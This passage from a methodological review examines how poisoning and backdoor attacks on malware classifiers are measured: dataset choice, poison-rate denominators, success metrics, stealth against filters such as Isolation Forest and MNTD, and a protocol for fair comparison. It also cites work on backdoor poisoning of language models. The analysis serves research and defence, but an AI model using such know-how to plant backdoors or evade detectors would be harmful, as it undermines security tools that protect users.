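| Features available for the trigger | 17 | 19 |
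| Training files | 120,000 | 208,000 |
| Poisoned files at a 1% rate | About 1,200 | About 2,080 |
| Software that reads the files | LIEF | pefile |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. The comparison between random and malware-like files is much better controlled, because nothing else changed within a release. We can say with some confidence that the choice of benign files raised MinPopulation's success by about 20 points on EMBER 2018 and 83 points on EMBER2024, but we don't know which property of EMBER2024 made that choice so important.

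The size of the training set used by Utomo and colleagues is uncertain. They describe a 20% sample of the 64-bit training files, which should contain 104,000 files because Joyce and colleagues list 520,000. Utomo and colleagues report 208,000, and their test set of 240,000 is also exactly double the 120,000 that Joyce and colleagues list. This could be a counting error, but if the software loaded every file twice, the classifier trained on many exact copies.

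Older data already allow a cleaner comparison. Elastic, which maintained EMBER, recomputed the features of the 2017 files with the code it used for the 2018 files. An experimenter could therefore run the same attack on equal numbers of files from each year, with the same 2,381 features and the same trigger features.

Even then, the files would differ in how they were selected as well as in year. Elastic warns that it changed its selection criteria and chose the 2018 files to be harder to classify. *EMBER Improvements*, a 2019 CAMLIS talk about the change, adds that the new process removed the worst outliers and reduced duplication in the feature space. Removing outliers could particularly affect a selector such as MinPopulation, because it leaves fewer rare values to choose from and may make the remaining ones easier to spot.

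### How many antivirus engines make a file malicious

Dataset makers decide how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it counts as malware. For the first EMBER release, Anderson and Roth required more than 40, and they counted a file as benign only if no engine flagged it. They called the result a relatively "easy" dataset. Joyce and colleagues required only five unrelated engines for EMBER2024.

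The two rules agree about extreme cases and disagree about much of what lies between them. The table adds a stricter policy under which a single detection is enough, and it assumes that at least five of the engines in the second row are unrelated:

| Engines that flag the file | First EMBER release | EMBER2024 | One detection is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
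| 12 | Neither | Malicious | Malicious |
| 3 | Neither | Neither | Malicious |
| 0 | Benign | Benign | Benign |

Anderson and Roth's paper describes only the 2017 files, so the 40-engine rule may not apply to EMBER 2018. Severi and colleagues attacked the first release and Utomo and colleagues used EMBER 2018, so the two studies drew on different populations of malware.

None of the attack studies discussed so far repeated an attack with a different cut-off, so its effect on success is conjecture. A high cut-off probably lowers success, because it keeps malware that most engines already recognise, and a trigger has to outweigh more evidence in such files. A low cut-off adds less obvious malware, which a trigger can more easily get classified as benign.

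The rule for benign files may matter as much. A dataset that accepts only files with no detections excludes harmless programs that one or two engines flag by mistake. Some of these would resemble malware, and malware-like files carried poison best in the experiments of Utomo and colleagues. A strict rule could therefore remove some of the files most useful to an attacker. It evidently does not remove them all, since EMBER2024 has such a rule and MinPopulation still reached 99.14%.

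Engines also change their verdicts over time. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but at least five unrelated engines flagged later. A company that labelled files on the first day would have put all of these in its benign class. Its classifier would then train on mislabelled malware before any attack, which would probably make it easier to poison into accepting similar files.

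### The age of the files and the order of the split

An attacker has to submit poison before the victim trains on it, and uses the trigger afterwards. A time-ordered split reproduces this sequence by training on earlier files and testing on later ones. A random split mixes the dates, so the classifier can learn from malware that did not exist when the attacker supposedly submitted the poison.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) re-examined three Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years. It argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 were commonly inflated by temporal bias and spatial bias. Temporal bias comes from splitting data in ways that the apps' dates would make impossible in practice, and spatial bias comes from using proportions of malware unlike those in real use. An extended version (2024) found that classifiers may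 perform inconsistently over time even when they are retrained.

Recent datasets make it easier to train on older files and test on newer ones. EMBER2024 contains the same number of files from each of 64 weeks, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. Joyce and colleagues reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.9969 on the test files and concluded that their features resist drift over short periods. Twelve weeks is too short to show how a classifier, or a backdoor in it, performs after a year.

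The effect of a random split on attack success is less clear than its effect on ordinary accuracy. The training set may contain correctly labelled relatives of the malware that the attacker later disguises, which would help the model recognise that malware and lower the attack's success rate. But a surrogate model trained on the same mixture of dates may match the victim model unusually closely, which would raise the success rate. Both effects are conjectures, and together they could raise or lower the rate.

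A study can also use time-ordered data without measuring the attack on future files. In their work on drift detection, Yang and colleagues trained the first model on older programs, then added the attacker's poisoned files to that training set and retrained from scratch. They kept files from a later month out of training and had the drift detector select the most unusual ones for inspection. But they measured attack success by adding the trigger to all the malware in the initial training set. The model had already been trained on those files, correctly labelled and without the trigger. The attack might succeed more often on new malware, which the model could not have memorised.

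A file's age can even reveal its class. In BODMAS, one of the two datasets in that study, the malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020, but the benign files go back to January 2007. A classifier might learn that programs built with old tools are usually benign. A trigger that makes a program look older would then have an advantage unrelated to the poison, and that advantage would disappear in a dataset whose two classes come from the same period. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) avoids this problem in part of its analysis by using only the benign files from the months that the malware covers.

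### Class balance, duplicates, families, packing and size

Five other properties of a dataset can also change an attack's success rate, although there is little direct evidence for most of them.

Class balance varies widely between datasets. EMBER's labelled files are half malicious and half benign, whereas Drebin has about 22 benign apps for every malicious one. A poison rate of 1% in Drebin means about 1,300 poisoned apps, or roughly one for every four malicious apps. In a balanced dataset of the same size, the same rate would mean one poisoned app for every 50 malicious ones. The shortage of malicious examples probably helps an attacker who wants files classified as benign, because the model already tends to predict that class, but this is a conjecture.

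Some researchers rebalance the data before training. Yang and colleagues had 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign Android apps in their initial training set, and duplicated randomly chosen malware to balance the classes. If this made the two classes equal, the training set grew from 45,489 rows to 81,894. An attacker who added 500 apps would then control 0.6% of the rows instead of 1.1%. Whether this lower poison rate makes the attack less successful is untested.

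Adding benign files to the test set changes precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, as Pendlebury and colleagues point out. Attack success does not change if the threshold stays the same, because it is measured only on malware. A model that detects 95% of malware and flags 1% of benign files has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set and 81% on one with Drebin's proportions. A study that uses precision or F1 to show that poisoning caused little collateral damage should therefore report the class balance too.

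Near-duplicates can remain in a dataset even after filtering. Joyce and colleagues looked for them only within each week, so a malware author who released a slightly changed program every week could contribute up to 64 near-copies to EMBER2024. Correctly labelled near-copies in the training set would probably lower attack success on the versions in the test set. Near-copies within the test set could move the result in either direction, because one success or failure would count many times.

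The mix of malware families has a similar effect. EMBER2024's labelled malware comes from 6,787 families, but the 12 largest account for 34% of the malicious files in its training and test sets. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of the files from those 12 families and 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate would be 57%, but only 40% in a dataset without those 12 families. These success rates are hypothetical, but Jigsaw Puzzle's success did vary considerably between the Android families it protected.

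Malware families that are absent from the training set also complicate comparisons. The EMBER2024 test set contains 2,709 files from 75 such families, each with at least ten test files. On these files combined with the benign test files, the baseline classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the full test set. Joyce and colleagues conclude that new families are harder to detect, but some of the drop would have happened with any malware, because this score tends to fall when malicious files make up a smaller share of the test files. If the classifier scores new families closer to its threshold, attacks on them should succeed more often, but the attack studies do not separate new families from old ones.

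Packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program inside a wrapper, may help or hinder the attacker. A packed benign program can look like malware, which makes it useful for poisoning, but it may also be harder to edit without breaking. Joyce and colleagues identified packers in 99,235 of their files, but they relied on antivirus reports, so the true total may be higher. An experimenter could test whether packing helps or hinders the attack by reporting success separately for packed and unpacked files.

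Finally, size limits exclude some files. EMBER2024 excludes files over 100 MB, and the Bi-Iocane experiments used only programs of 1 MB or less. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) reports that a single program can exceed 40 GB and that malware authors deliberately enlarge files to slow inspection. A low limit probably raises the share of files that can carry a trigger, at least when the trigger sets a target size. Oversized files caused most of the failed insertions in Severi and colleagues' experiments, but the study did not compare datasets with different size limits.

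### Detectors on files from another source

Studies without any poisoning show how poorly results can transfer between datasets, even when the features are identical. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained classifiers on EMBER 2018 and BODMAS together and tested them on four other collections. All the files had the same 2,381 features, which the researchers reduced to as few as 128. These are the results for LightGBM with the 384 most useful features:

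| Test files | Date of files | F1 | Area under ROC curve | Malware detected at 1% false alarms | Malware detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out EMBER and BODMAS | Up to 2020 | 98.27% | 99.84% | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in real use | 2022 | 98.22% | 99.79% | 96.28% | 81.10% |
| INFERNO, tools built for security testing | Not stated | 92.30% | 97.72% | 86.47% | 81.91% |
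| SOREL-20M, a large general collection | 2017 to 2019 | 83.50% | 94.92% | 35.46% | 14.78% |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised files | 2022 | 83.73% | 55.03% | 9.36% | 2.97% |

Time alone cannot explain these differences. Detection at 1% false alarms fell by barely a point on TRITIUM, which is newer than all the training files, but by 62 points on SOREL-20M, which overlaps with the training period under both sets of dates the paper gives. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) places TRITIUM in roughly the same period as the training data, but Vieira and colleagues date it later, which makes its good result more surprising.

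Adding ERMDS to the training data did not make the detector generalize better. LightGBM's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 35.46% to 6.04% on SOREL-20M and hardly changed on TRITIUM. The researchers suggest that disguised files spread out each class and reduce the gap between the classes. A smaller gap might also make a backdoor easier to plant, but they did not test any attacks.

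In the study, adding ERMDS also appeared to cut detection on INFERNO from 81.91% to 45.15% at a 0.1% false alarm rate. But INFERNO has only 1,432 benign files, so that rate allows just one false alarm, and a single unusual benign program could account for much of the change.

The F1 score of 83.73% on ERMDS looks respectable, but the area under the curve is close to guessing. These two scores are incompatible with the paper's counts of 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files. If the counts are swapped, a detector that flagged every file would have an F1 score of about 83.5%, so the high F1 probably reflects the class balance. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, give another reason to distrust high scores. They found that several malware datasets contain dominant features that bias classification, and showed that simple baselines can do well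 on them. An attack that uses a dominant feature may owe part of its success to the dataset, though this too is a conjecture.

These losses also change the meaning of an attack success rate, which counts only malware that the clean model detects. Suppose a backdoor succeeds on 80% of that malware at the 1% false-alarm threshold. On the held-out files, the share of all malware that goes undetected would rise from 2.5% to 80.5%. On SOREL-20M, it would rise less, from about 65% to 93%, because the clean model already misses most of the malware.

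An attack's measured success may also depend on where the attacker's data comes from. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a random 10% of the victim's training files, and Severi and colleagues gave one of theirs 20%. Such samples share the sources, dates and labelling rules of the victim's full training set. A real attacker may have only a public collection, and a surrogate model trained on it could rely on different features from the victim's model. Researchers could measure this effect by computing one trigger on SOREL-20M files and another on an equal number of EMBER 2018 files, then testing both against a victim trained on EMBER 2018.

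## Poison budgets and measures of success: when equal numbers mean different things

Two studies can use the same files, model and attacker and still be hard to compare, because researchers calculate poison rates and success rates in different ways. As a result, the same percentage can describe attacks of very different sizes.

### One attack with four poison rates

Studies differ in which files they count in the denominator of the poison rate. Suppose a company has 99,000 clean training files, 49,000 of them benign. An attacker wants the model to misclassify 20 particular programs, and adds 50 poisoned files for each program, all labelled benign. The company trained an earlier model on 90,000 of the clean files and now fine-tunes it on the other 9,000 plus the poisoned files.

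| Denominator | Calculation | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |
| Files labelled benign | 1,000 / 50,000 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning set | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Whole training set, counting the poison for one target | 50 / 100,000 | 0.05% |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest, although the attacker submitted the same 1,000 files in every case.

Malware studies report poison rates in four different ways. The 6,000 files poisoned by Severi and colleagues are 1% of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, but 2% of the benign ones. Tian and colleagues give their poison as a share of the benign files, the RAMP experiments give it as a share of the fine-tuning set, and the abstract of the Bi-Iocane study gives the rate per target.

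Some studies also leave the poison out of the denominator when they calculate the poisoning rate. In the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments of 2022, Yang, Chen and colleagues set the poison at 0.1% of the original training set. A rate b calculated this way becomes b / (1 + b) when the denominator includes the poison. The correction is negligible at 0.1%, but it turns 10% into 9.1% and 50% into 33%. Rates that high occur in object detection, where *BadDet+* notes that the meaning of "poisoning rate" varies between the attacks it compares.

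The same poisoning percentage can also require very different numbers of files. A rate of 1% means about 1,200 files in the EMBER 2018 experiments of Utomo and colleagues, but 100,000 for a company that trains on 10 million. Large training sets therefore offer some protection if the attack's success depends on the percentage, but none if it depends on the count.

For language models, evidence suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes an experiment that poisoned one model at different points in its training. The amount of clean data the model had already trained on did not affect the attack's success, although the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each training batch contained more of them. It's unclear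 whether this holds for malware classifiers. In the image experiments described earlier, Convex Polytope's success fell from 33% to 4% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 50,000 images, even though the poisoning rate stayed at 1%.

### The budget behind Bi-Iocane's 0.06%

Bi-Iocane achieved an average success rate of 92.08% with a poison budget of 0.06% per target, but each model was trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* lists the overall poisoning rate as 3.711% in its results table.

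The published description leads to a slightly different figure. The training set was 70% of 241,070 files, and the largest budget was 100 poisoned files per target:

training files = 0.7 × 241,070 = 168,749

poisoned files = 60 × 100 = 6,000

overall poison rate = 6,000 / (168,749 + 6,000) = 3.43%

Leaving the poison out of the denominator, contrary to the paper's own formula, gives 3.56%, which is still too low. However, all five overall rates in the paper fit a different calculation, where N is the stated number of poisoned files per target:

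overall poison rate = 62 × (N + 1) / 168,749

With N = 100, this gives 3.711%. The two extra targets could be the WannaCry malware and a Kaspersky program, which the researchers also tested individually. The extra file per target could be the first relabelled file, if N counts only the variants made from it. The paper's per-target rate of 0.004% of the training set also suggests an extra file, because six files would give that rate and five would give 0.003%. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not explain how they counted. If it's right, it is unclear whether the models tested on the 60 targets had trained on poison for the other two.

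The gap between 3.4% and 3.7% hardly matters, but the gap between 0.06% and 3.7% does, because the 92.08% success rate comes from models trained on the larger amount of poison. Poison for one target may have helped or hindered the attack on another, and testing this would require training a separate model for each target.

The two programs tested individually are better evidence that the small budget can work. With 100 poisoned files per program, all eight detectors misclassified both programs, whether the labels came from Microsoft Defender or from 13 engines. With the smallest budget, the success rate was between 50% and 75%. These results support the claim that about 0.06% poison can be enough for one target, but they come from only two programs.

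An attacker with one target would care about the 0.06%, since it shows how many files to prepare. A company deciding whether it could have noticed the poison in the 60-target experiment should use the overall rate, because there were at least 6,000 poisoned files to find.

### Converting one success measure into another

Readers can convert some published measures into an attack success rate, but not others:

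| Published measure | Can it be converted? | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on triggered malware that the clean model recognised | Yes, by subtracting it from 100% | Nothing |
| Share of all triggered malware that the poisoned model misses | Usually only to a range | The clean model's verdict on each triggered file |
| Loss of recall on ordinary malware | No | A new test, because these files have no trigger |
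| Success on chosen targets | No | A new test on malware that carries a trigger |

Recall is the share of malware that a model detects. When Dolejš and colleagues poisoned their classifier, its recall fell by 8.69 percentage points from 94.72%. Dividing the drop by the original recall shows that the poisoned model missed at least 9.2% of the malware the clean model had detected. The true share could be higher, because the poisoned model may also have detected some files that the clean model missed. This share is about as close as an availability attack can come to an attack success rate, but it doesn't measure how the same model would respond to a trigger.

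Overall accuracy doesn't measure an attack's success on chosen targets. Bi-Iocane's 60 targets came from a test set of about 48,200 files. If a poisoned model misclassified all 60 and nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall by only 0.12 percentage points.

Bi-Iocane's average also combines two kinds of error. With labels from 13 engines and the largest budget, the attack succeeded on 96.66% of the malicious targets and 87.50% of the benign ones, which average to 92.08%. The 96.66% is the better figure to compare with a backdoor that hides malware, although the two attacks still have different goals.

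### Testing altered files on the clean model

As noted earlier, a trigger can also fool a clean model. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 malware files, with and without a trigger, on a clean model and a poisoned one:

| Malware missed, of 1,000 | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 50 | 60 |
| With the trigger | 300 | 800 |

A study that tested only the poisoned model on triggered files would report 80% success. But the trigger alone adds 250 misses and the poison alone adds 10, while using both adds 750. The 490 misses beyond the sum of the separate effects are the best estimate of what the backdoor contributed.

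The table is still not enough to calculate an attack success rate. The clean model detects 700 of the triggered files, and the totals do not show how many of those 700 the poisoned model misses. If the poisoned model misses every file that the clean model misses, the other 500 of its 800 misses are among those 700, and the rate is 500 / 700, or 71%. If it detects 200 of the files that the clean model misses, its 800 misses must include all 700, and the rate is 100%.

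Published definitions of success vary on this point. Utomo and colleagues count triggered malware that the clean model detects and the poisoned model passes, so their measure includes the control. Severi and colleagues count malware that was previously recognised, and Yang, Chen and colleagues count test files that the clean model classifies correctly, on the grounds that other malware doesn't need a backdoor. Neither of these last two definitions makes clear whether the clean model had to recognise the file with its trigger or without it. If the clean model only had to recognise the file without its trigger, some of the reported success could be ordinary evasion.

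The control probably matters most for triggers made from benign-looking values, such as those of the Combined strategy. Severi and colleagues ran a related test, adding triggers to benign files and scoring them with a clean EmberNN. With the Independent strategy's triggers, the clean network often classified nearly all of these files as malicious. With the Combined strategy's triggers, its accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. A trigger that makes benign files look malicious is unlikely to help malware evade a clean model, so the Independent strategy's success on EmberNN is probably due to the poison. The test doesn't show whether the Combined strategy's triggers would help malware evade a clean model, because it did not include malware.

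The evasion results of Dolejš and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In their lightest alteration, they added two imports to each malware file. The surrogate model then judged 32.6% of the altered files benign, but only 2.9% of the malware it had originally detected changed to benign. If b is the share of files that the surrogate already judged benign, and e is the share of the rest that the alteration changed, then

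share judged benign afterwards = b + (1 − b) × e

All five alterations in the study fit this formula with b at about 30%. The surrogate had therefore already missed nearly all the malware that the lightest alteration appeared to help evade detection.

Bi-Iocane's targets have no trigger, and every detector classified them correctly before poisoning, which largely rules out errors that would have occurred without the poison. Retraining can still change a few verdicts by chance, and training a second clean model would show how many.

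### Lower recall or a higher threshold?

The poisoning experiment that Dolejš and colleagues published in May 2026 imitates a company that keeps adding outside files to its training data. The company's LightGBM model trained on 40% of the data, and the researchers aimed for false alarms on 0.5% of benign files. The poison was malware altered in one of five ways and labelled benign. The table lists the results in order of the model's threshold:

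| What the attacker added to each file | Poison rate | Threshold | Recall | False positives | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 0.5970 | 94.72% | 3.20% | 0.9922 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 0.6737 | 93.44% | 2.08% | 0.9927 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 0.6778 | 93.48% | 2.12% | 0.9927 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 0.6995 | 93.12% | 2.00% | 0.9922 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 0.7012 | 92.96% | 1.92% | 0.9924 |
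| 2 imports | 2.85% | 0.7943 | 86.03% | 0.92% | 0.9918 |

Recall and false positives both fall as the threshold rises, except for a tiny reversal between the second and third rows. Raising the threshold would lower both in any model. Recall also fell most where the amount of poison was smallest and the threshold was highest. Much of the lost recall may therefore reflect the change in threshold rather than a weaker model.

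The poison's labels could have raised the threshold. If the company sets its threshold on data that contain the poison, each mislabelled file that scores as malware counts as a false alarm. In a balanced training set, a 2.85% poison rate would make up about 5.5% of the files labelled benign, eleven times the 0.5% allowance for false alarms. The threshold would have to rise above most of the poisoned files' scores. Lightly altered malware would have the greatest effect, because it still looks most like malware.

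This explanation also fits the finding that performance stayed stable when the poisoned files were labelled correctly. The researchers attribute the damage to wrong labels and suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the decision boundary. Both explanations could be partly right.

ROC AUC averages recall over every possible false-positive rate, but a security company uses only the lowest ones. If recall fell by 8.69 points at every false-positive rate up to 1% and nowhere else, the AUC would fall by only 0.0009. The measured AUC drop of 0.0004 therefore doesn't rule out a real loss of recall at the rates a company would use.

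To decide, the researchers would need to compare the clean and poisoned models at the same false-positive rate on the same clean test files. Let R be recall at the false-positive rate in brackets. The loss then has two parts:

R clean (3.20%) − R poisoned (0.92%) = [R clean (3.20%) − R clean (0.92%)] + [R clean (0.92%) − R poisoned (0.92%)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the stricter threshold, and the second measures the effect of the poison on the model. The missing number is R clean (0.92%). If R clean (0.92%) were 88%, the threshold would account for 6.72 of the 8.69 points and the poison for 1.97. If it were 94%, nearly all of the loss would come from the poison. Applying the old threshold of 0.5970 to the poisoned model would not be a substitute for this number, because retraining can shift all the scores.

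The test should also use more files. Every false-positive rate in the table is a multiple of 0.04%, which suggests about 2,500 benign test files. The fall from 3.20% to 0.92% would then be from 80 false positives to 23.

Even if the threshold explains the attack's whole effect, a company that resets its threshold automatically would still miss more malware. But the remedy would be much easier, since the company could keep the model and set the threshold using files it trusts.

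A change in false positives cannot explain the strongest backdoor results on EMBER. Severi and colleagues' 2020 8-feature attack raised LightGBM's false-positive rate only from 1.12% to 1.16%, whereas a stricter threshold for flagging malware would have lowered it.

### Why stealth has no single score

Researchers usually judge stealth by how little clean accuracy changes, how much of the poison a filter removes, or how much the attacker has to change each file. These measures often give conflicting results, and any formula that combines them must weight each one.

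The results of Utomo and colleagues on EMBER 2018 are a good illustration. Three of their eight selectors, used with malware-like files, left clean accuracy at almost the same level, between 97.78% and 97.92%. They differed much more in attack success and in the share of poison that an Isolation Forest removed. Suppose we score each selector as

score = attack success rate − w × share of poison removed

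where w is the number of points of success that one point of removal is worth:

| Selector | Success | Poison removed | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountAbsSHAP | 98.87% | 99.71% | **98.9** | 49.0 | −50.7 |
| Quantile95 | 93.74% | 6.33% | 93.7 | **90.6** | 84.2 |
| CombinedSHAP | 86.86% | 0.00% | 86.9 | 86.9 | **86.9** |

Each of the three scores highest of the eight selectors at one of these weights. CountAbsSHAP scores highest only when w is below about 0.055, and CombinedSHAP overtakes Quantile95 at about 1.09. The data don't determine w. An attacker would choose a low value if they expected no filter and a high one if they expected a strict filter.

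Retraining the model on filtered data and measuring the attack's success again tests a filter better than counting the files it removed, because the count can be a poor guide to what remains of the attack. Severi and colleagues did this on EmberNN with rare-value triggers limited to 17 features. Before filtering, the network detected 41.0% of triggered malware. A clustering method called HDBSCAN removed 3,075 of the 6,000 poisoned files, but detection fell to 35.1% after retraining. Spectral Signature, which looks for files that stand out along the data's main direction of variation, removed only 906, yet detection rose to 64.1%.

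HDBSCAN removed half of the poison but also 137,597 benign files, so the poison's share of the files labelled benign fell only from about 2% to about 1.8%. This may explain part of the result. Variation between training runs could also have contributed.

Attack success after filtering still depends on the filter. Utomo and colleagues found that, across the two EMBER releases, HDBSCAN removed between 26.50% and 43.70% of the poison created with the Quantile95 and CorrCountAbsSHAP selectors, while the Isolation Forest removed between 1.13% and 29.09%. An attack that evades filters may also be detectable in the finished model. The Combined strategy's poison mostly escaped the Isolation Forest on LightGBM, but MNTD, which inspects the trained model, could detect the backdoor. In tests by Yang, Chen and colleagues, MNTD's AUC was 0.919, or 0.800 without a step that tunes its test inputs.

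The poison budget also affects stealth. The MNTD tests used 4% poison and the Isolation Forest tests used 1%, so the type of detector may not fully explain why their results differ. In experiments on small images, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that detectors generally find more backdoored models as the poison rate rises. Its main tests used a low rate to make detection hard, while the original papers on the older detectors used much higher rates and reported much better detection. A claim that an attack evades a detector should therefore include the poison rate.

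Filtering also discards clean files. Dolejš and colleagues combined three models into a filter and tested it on poison with 8 added imports and 8 added sections. It removed 95.6% of the poison but rejected 15.5% of clean files. One of the three, a model that examines file structure, caught 94.2% of the poison by itself. The published removal rates cover only this heaviest alteration, not the two-import version that reduced recall most. Whether losing 15.5% of the clean files is acceptable depends on how easily the company can replace them.

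Changes to files have no common unit, and neither do trigger sizes. The two-import alteration made files 75 KB larger on average, and the heaviest alteration added 758 KB. Bi-Iocane overwrote about 9 bytes per million on average to reverse a single antivirus engine's malware verdict. An analyst who looks for files of unusual size might notice the added data but not the overwritten bytes, while a tool that compares each file with a known original could find both.

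## How to run a fair comparison of poisoning attacks on malware classifiers

In a fair comparison, researchers test every attack on the same files and victim classifier, under the same limits, and then check whether the result holds under other conditions. Many of the errors they need to avoid also occur elsewhere in security research, where several teams have counted them.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model learns from information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. Unsuitable performance measures, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable threat models each affected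 more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the errors found in them.

The team also measured how much sampling bias can distort results. They trained a classifier with Drebin features on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and its recall was 96.4%. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, recall was 84.6%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A link to Google Play was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. A poisoning attack tested on such data could succeed or fail because of this difference in origin.

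Newer reviews have found similar problems in neighbouring fields. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine errors in 72 papers on large language models and security, and found at least one in each. The papers themselves discussed 15.7% of the errors found. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) looked for 11 errors in 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and found an average of 5.8 per paper. The three reviews used different lists of errors, so their counts don't show whether research has improved. None gives a separate figure for poisoning attacks on malware classifiers.

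Sharing code does not solve the problem by itself. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) points out that reviewers who rerun a paper's code often miss flaws in the study's design. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading the list by Arp and colleagues and the older rules for malware experiments by Rossow and colleagues before designing an experiment. The older rules cover how to build datasets, handle benign software and report which programs the researchers ran.

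### A protocol in eight steps

1. State the question, and choose the measure that will answer it. "Which of these attacks hides the most malware from a classifier that the attacker can't inspect?" is a question an experiment can answer. "Which attack is best?" allows researchers to pick a favourable measure after seeing the results, or to compare attacks with different goals.

2. Fix one threat model. Every attack should have the same knowledge, the same access to the victim and the same control over files and labels. Otherwise, the comparison may credit an attack with a power that the experimenter gave to the attacker. For example, Xin and colleagues note that backdoors are typically easier to implement with wrong labels, because the attacker can impose the association directly.

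3. Start from the same raw files. Each attack should alter copies of the same programs, and the experimenter should then extract their features again. This prevents one attack from getting files that carry a trigger more easily, or from making changes to a vector that no working file could produce.

4. Apply the same extraction and split. Run one version of the extractor on every file, and separate the test files by date before any other processing. Arp and colleagues found that researchers often compute word weights or similar statistics over the whole dataset, which leaks information from the test files into training. Feature selection and scaling should use only the training files, with the poison included, because a real company would not know which files to leave out. The same applies to removing duplicates from the training set.

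5. Give each attack the same budget and tuning effort. The budget covers poisoned files, queries and permitted changes, and the tuning effort is the number of settings the experimenter tries. Utomo and colleagues tried three versions of their quantile selector and put the strongest, Quantile95, in the main tables. If three equally strong versions each had a standard error of 5 points, the best of them would look about 4 points stronger than it was, on average. Tuning on separate validation files avoids this bias.

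6. Retrain several times. Each run should use a new random seed and a new selection of files to poison. If only the seed changes, the results may apply only to one lucky or unlucky set of poisoned files.

7. Score every model with the same measures at the same false positive rate. The experimenter should set each threshold on trusted benign files and then measure the false positive rate on separate test files. This prevents the problem in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, where recall and false positives fell together and nobody could tell how much of the loss came from the threshold. The test also needs enough benign files. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 files should produce about 10 false positives, but chance could easily make that 4 or 16. With 100,000 files, the usual range is 80 to 120.

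8. Repeat the comparison under other conditions chosen in advance. Researchers who choose the conditions afterwards may keep those that favour their own attack, even without meaning to. A dated public plan lets readers check which planned tests are missing.

Under this protocol, the success rates of different attacks may have different denominators, because the attacks use different triggers and the clean model may not detect the same triggered files for each. The experimenter should therefore also report the share of the whole malware test set that the poisoned model misses, using the same files for every attack.

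### How many times to retrain

The results of Utomo and colleagues on EMBER 2018 show why three runs can be too few. With randomly chosen benign files, MinPopulation succeeded on 77.71 ± 14.52% of the malware and CountAbsSHAP on 69.68 ± 6.34%. The gap is 8.03 points. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n is the number of runs per attack, then

standard error of the gap = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n) = √((14.52² + 6.34²) / 3) ≈ 9.1 points

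The standard error is larger than the gap between CountAbsSHAP and MinPopulation. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 10 points in favor of CountAbsSHAP to 26 points in favor of MinPopulation, so the experiment does not show which selector is stronger.

To plan a better experiment, a researcher can ask how many runs would detect a true gap of this size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the attacks were equal. The usual normal approximation gives

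n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / gap² ≈ 7.85 × 251.0 / 64.5 ≈ 30.6

or 31 runs per attack. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This calculation assumes that the true gap is 8 points, that the runs are independent and that average success rates are roughly normally distributed. It also treats the two standard deviations as exact, although a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

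Utomo and colleagues do not say how they calculated the standard deviations. They may have divided the sum of squared deviations by three, which describes the spread of their three runs, or by two, which estimates how much further runs would vary. Some of their other figures suggest that they divided by three. For example, they report a poison removal rate of 99.71 ± 0.41%, which is what dividing by three gives for two runs at 100% and one at about 99.1%. If they divided by three, the comparison needs 46 runs per attack, not 31.

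Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. In each pair, both attacks would use the same training files, benign programs and random seed, so some of the random variation would cancel out. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, 20 pairs would be enough.

Researchers should decide the smallest gap that matters before they calculate the number of runs. On EMBER2024, the same two selectors differed by only 0.32 points with random files. Confirming that gap would take about 300 runs per attack, and few attackers or defenders would care about a difference that small. For a 5-point gap, the formula gives 79 runs on EMBER 2018 but only 2 on EMBER2024, where the results varied much less. Two runs are too few to trust the formula, so a sensible plan would set a minimum of perhaps five and estimate the variation from a pilot experiment.

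### A worked study

Suppose a team wants to compare three clean-label backdoor attacks, A, B and C, that hide malware from a Windows classifier. The team plans the following study:

| What varies | Levels |
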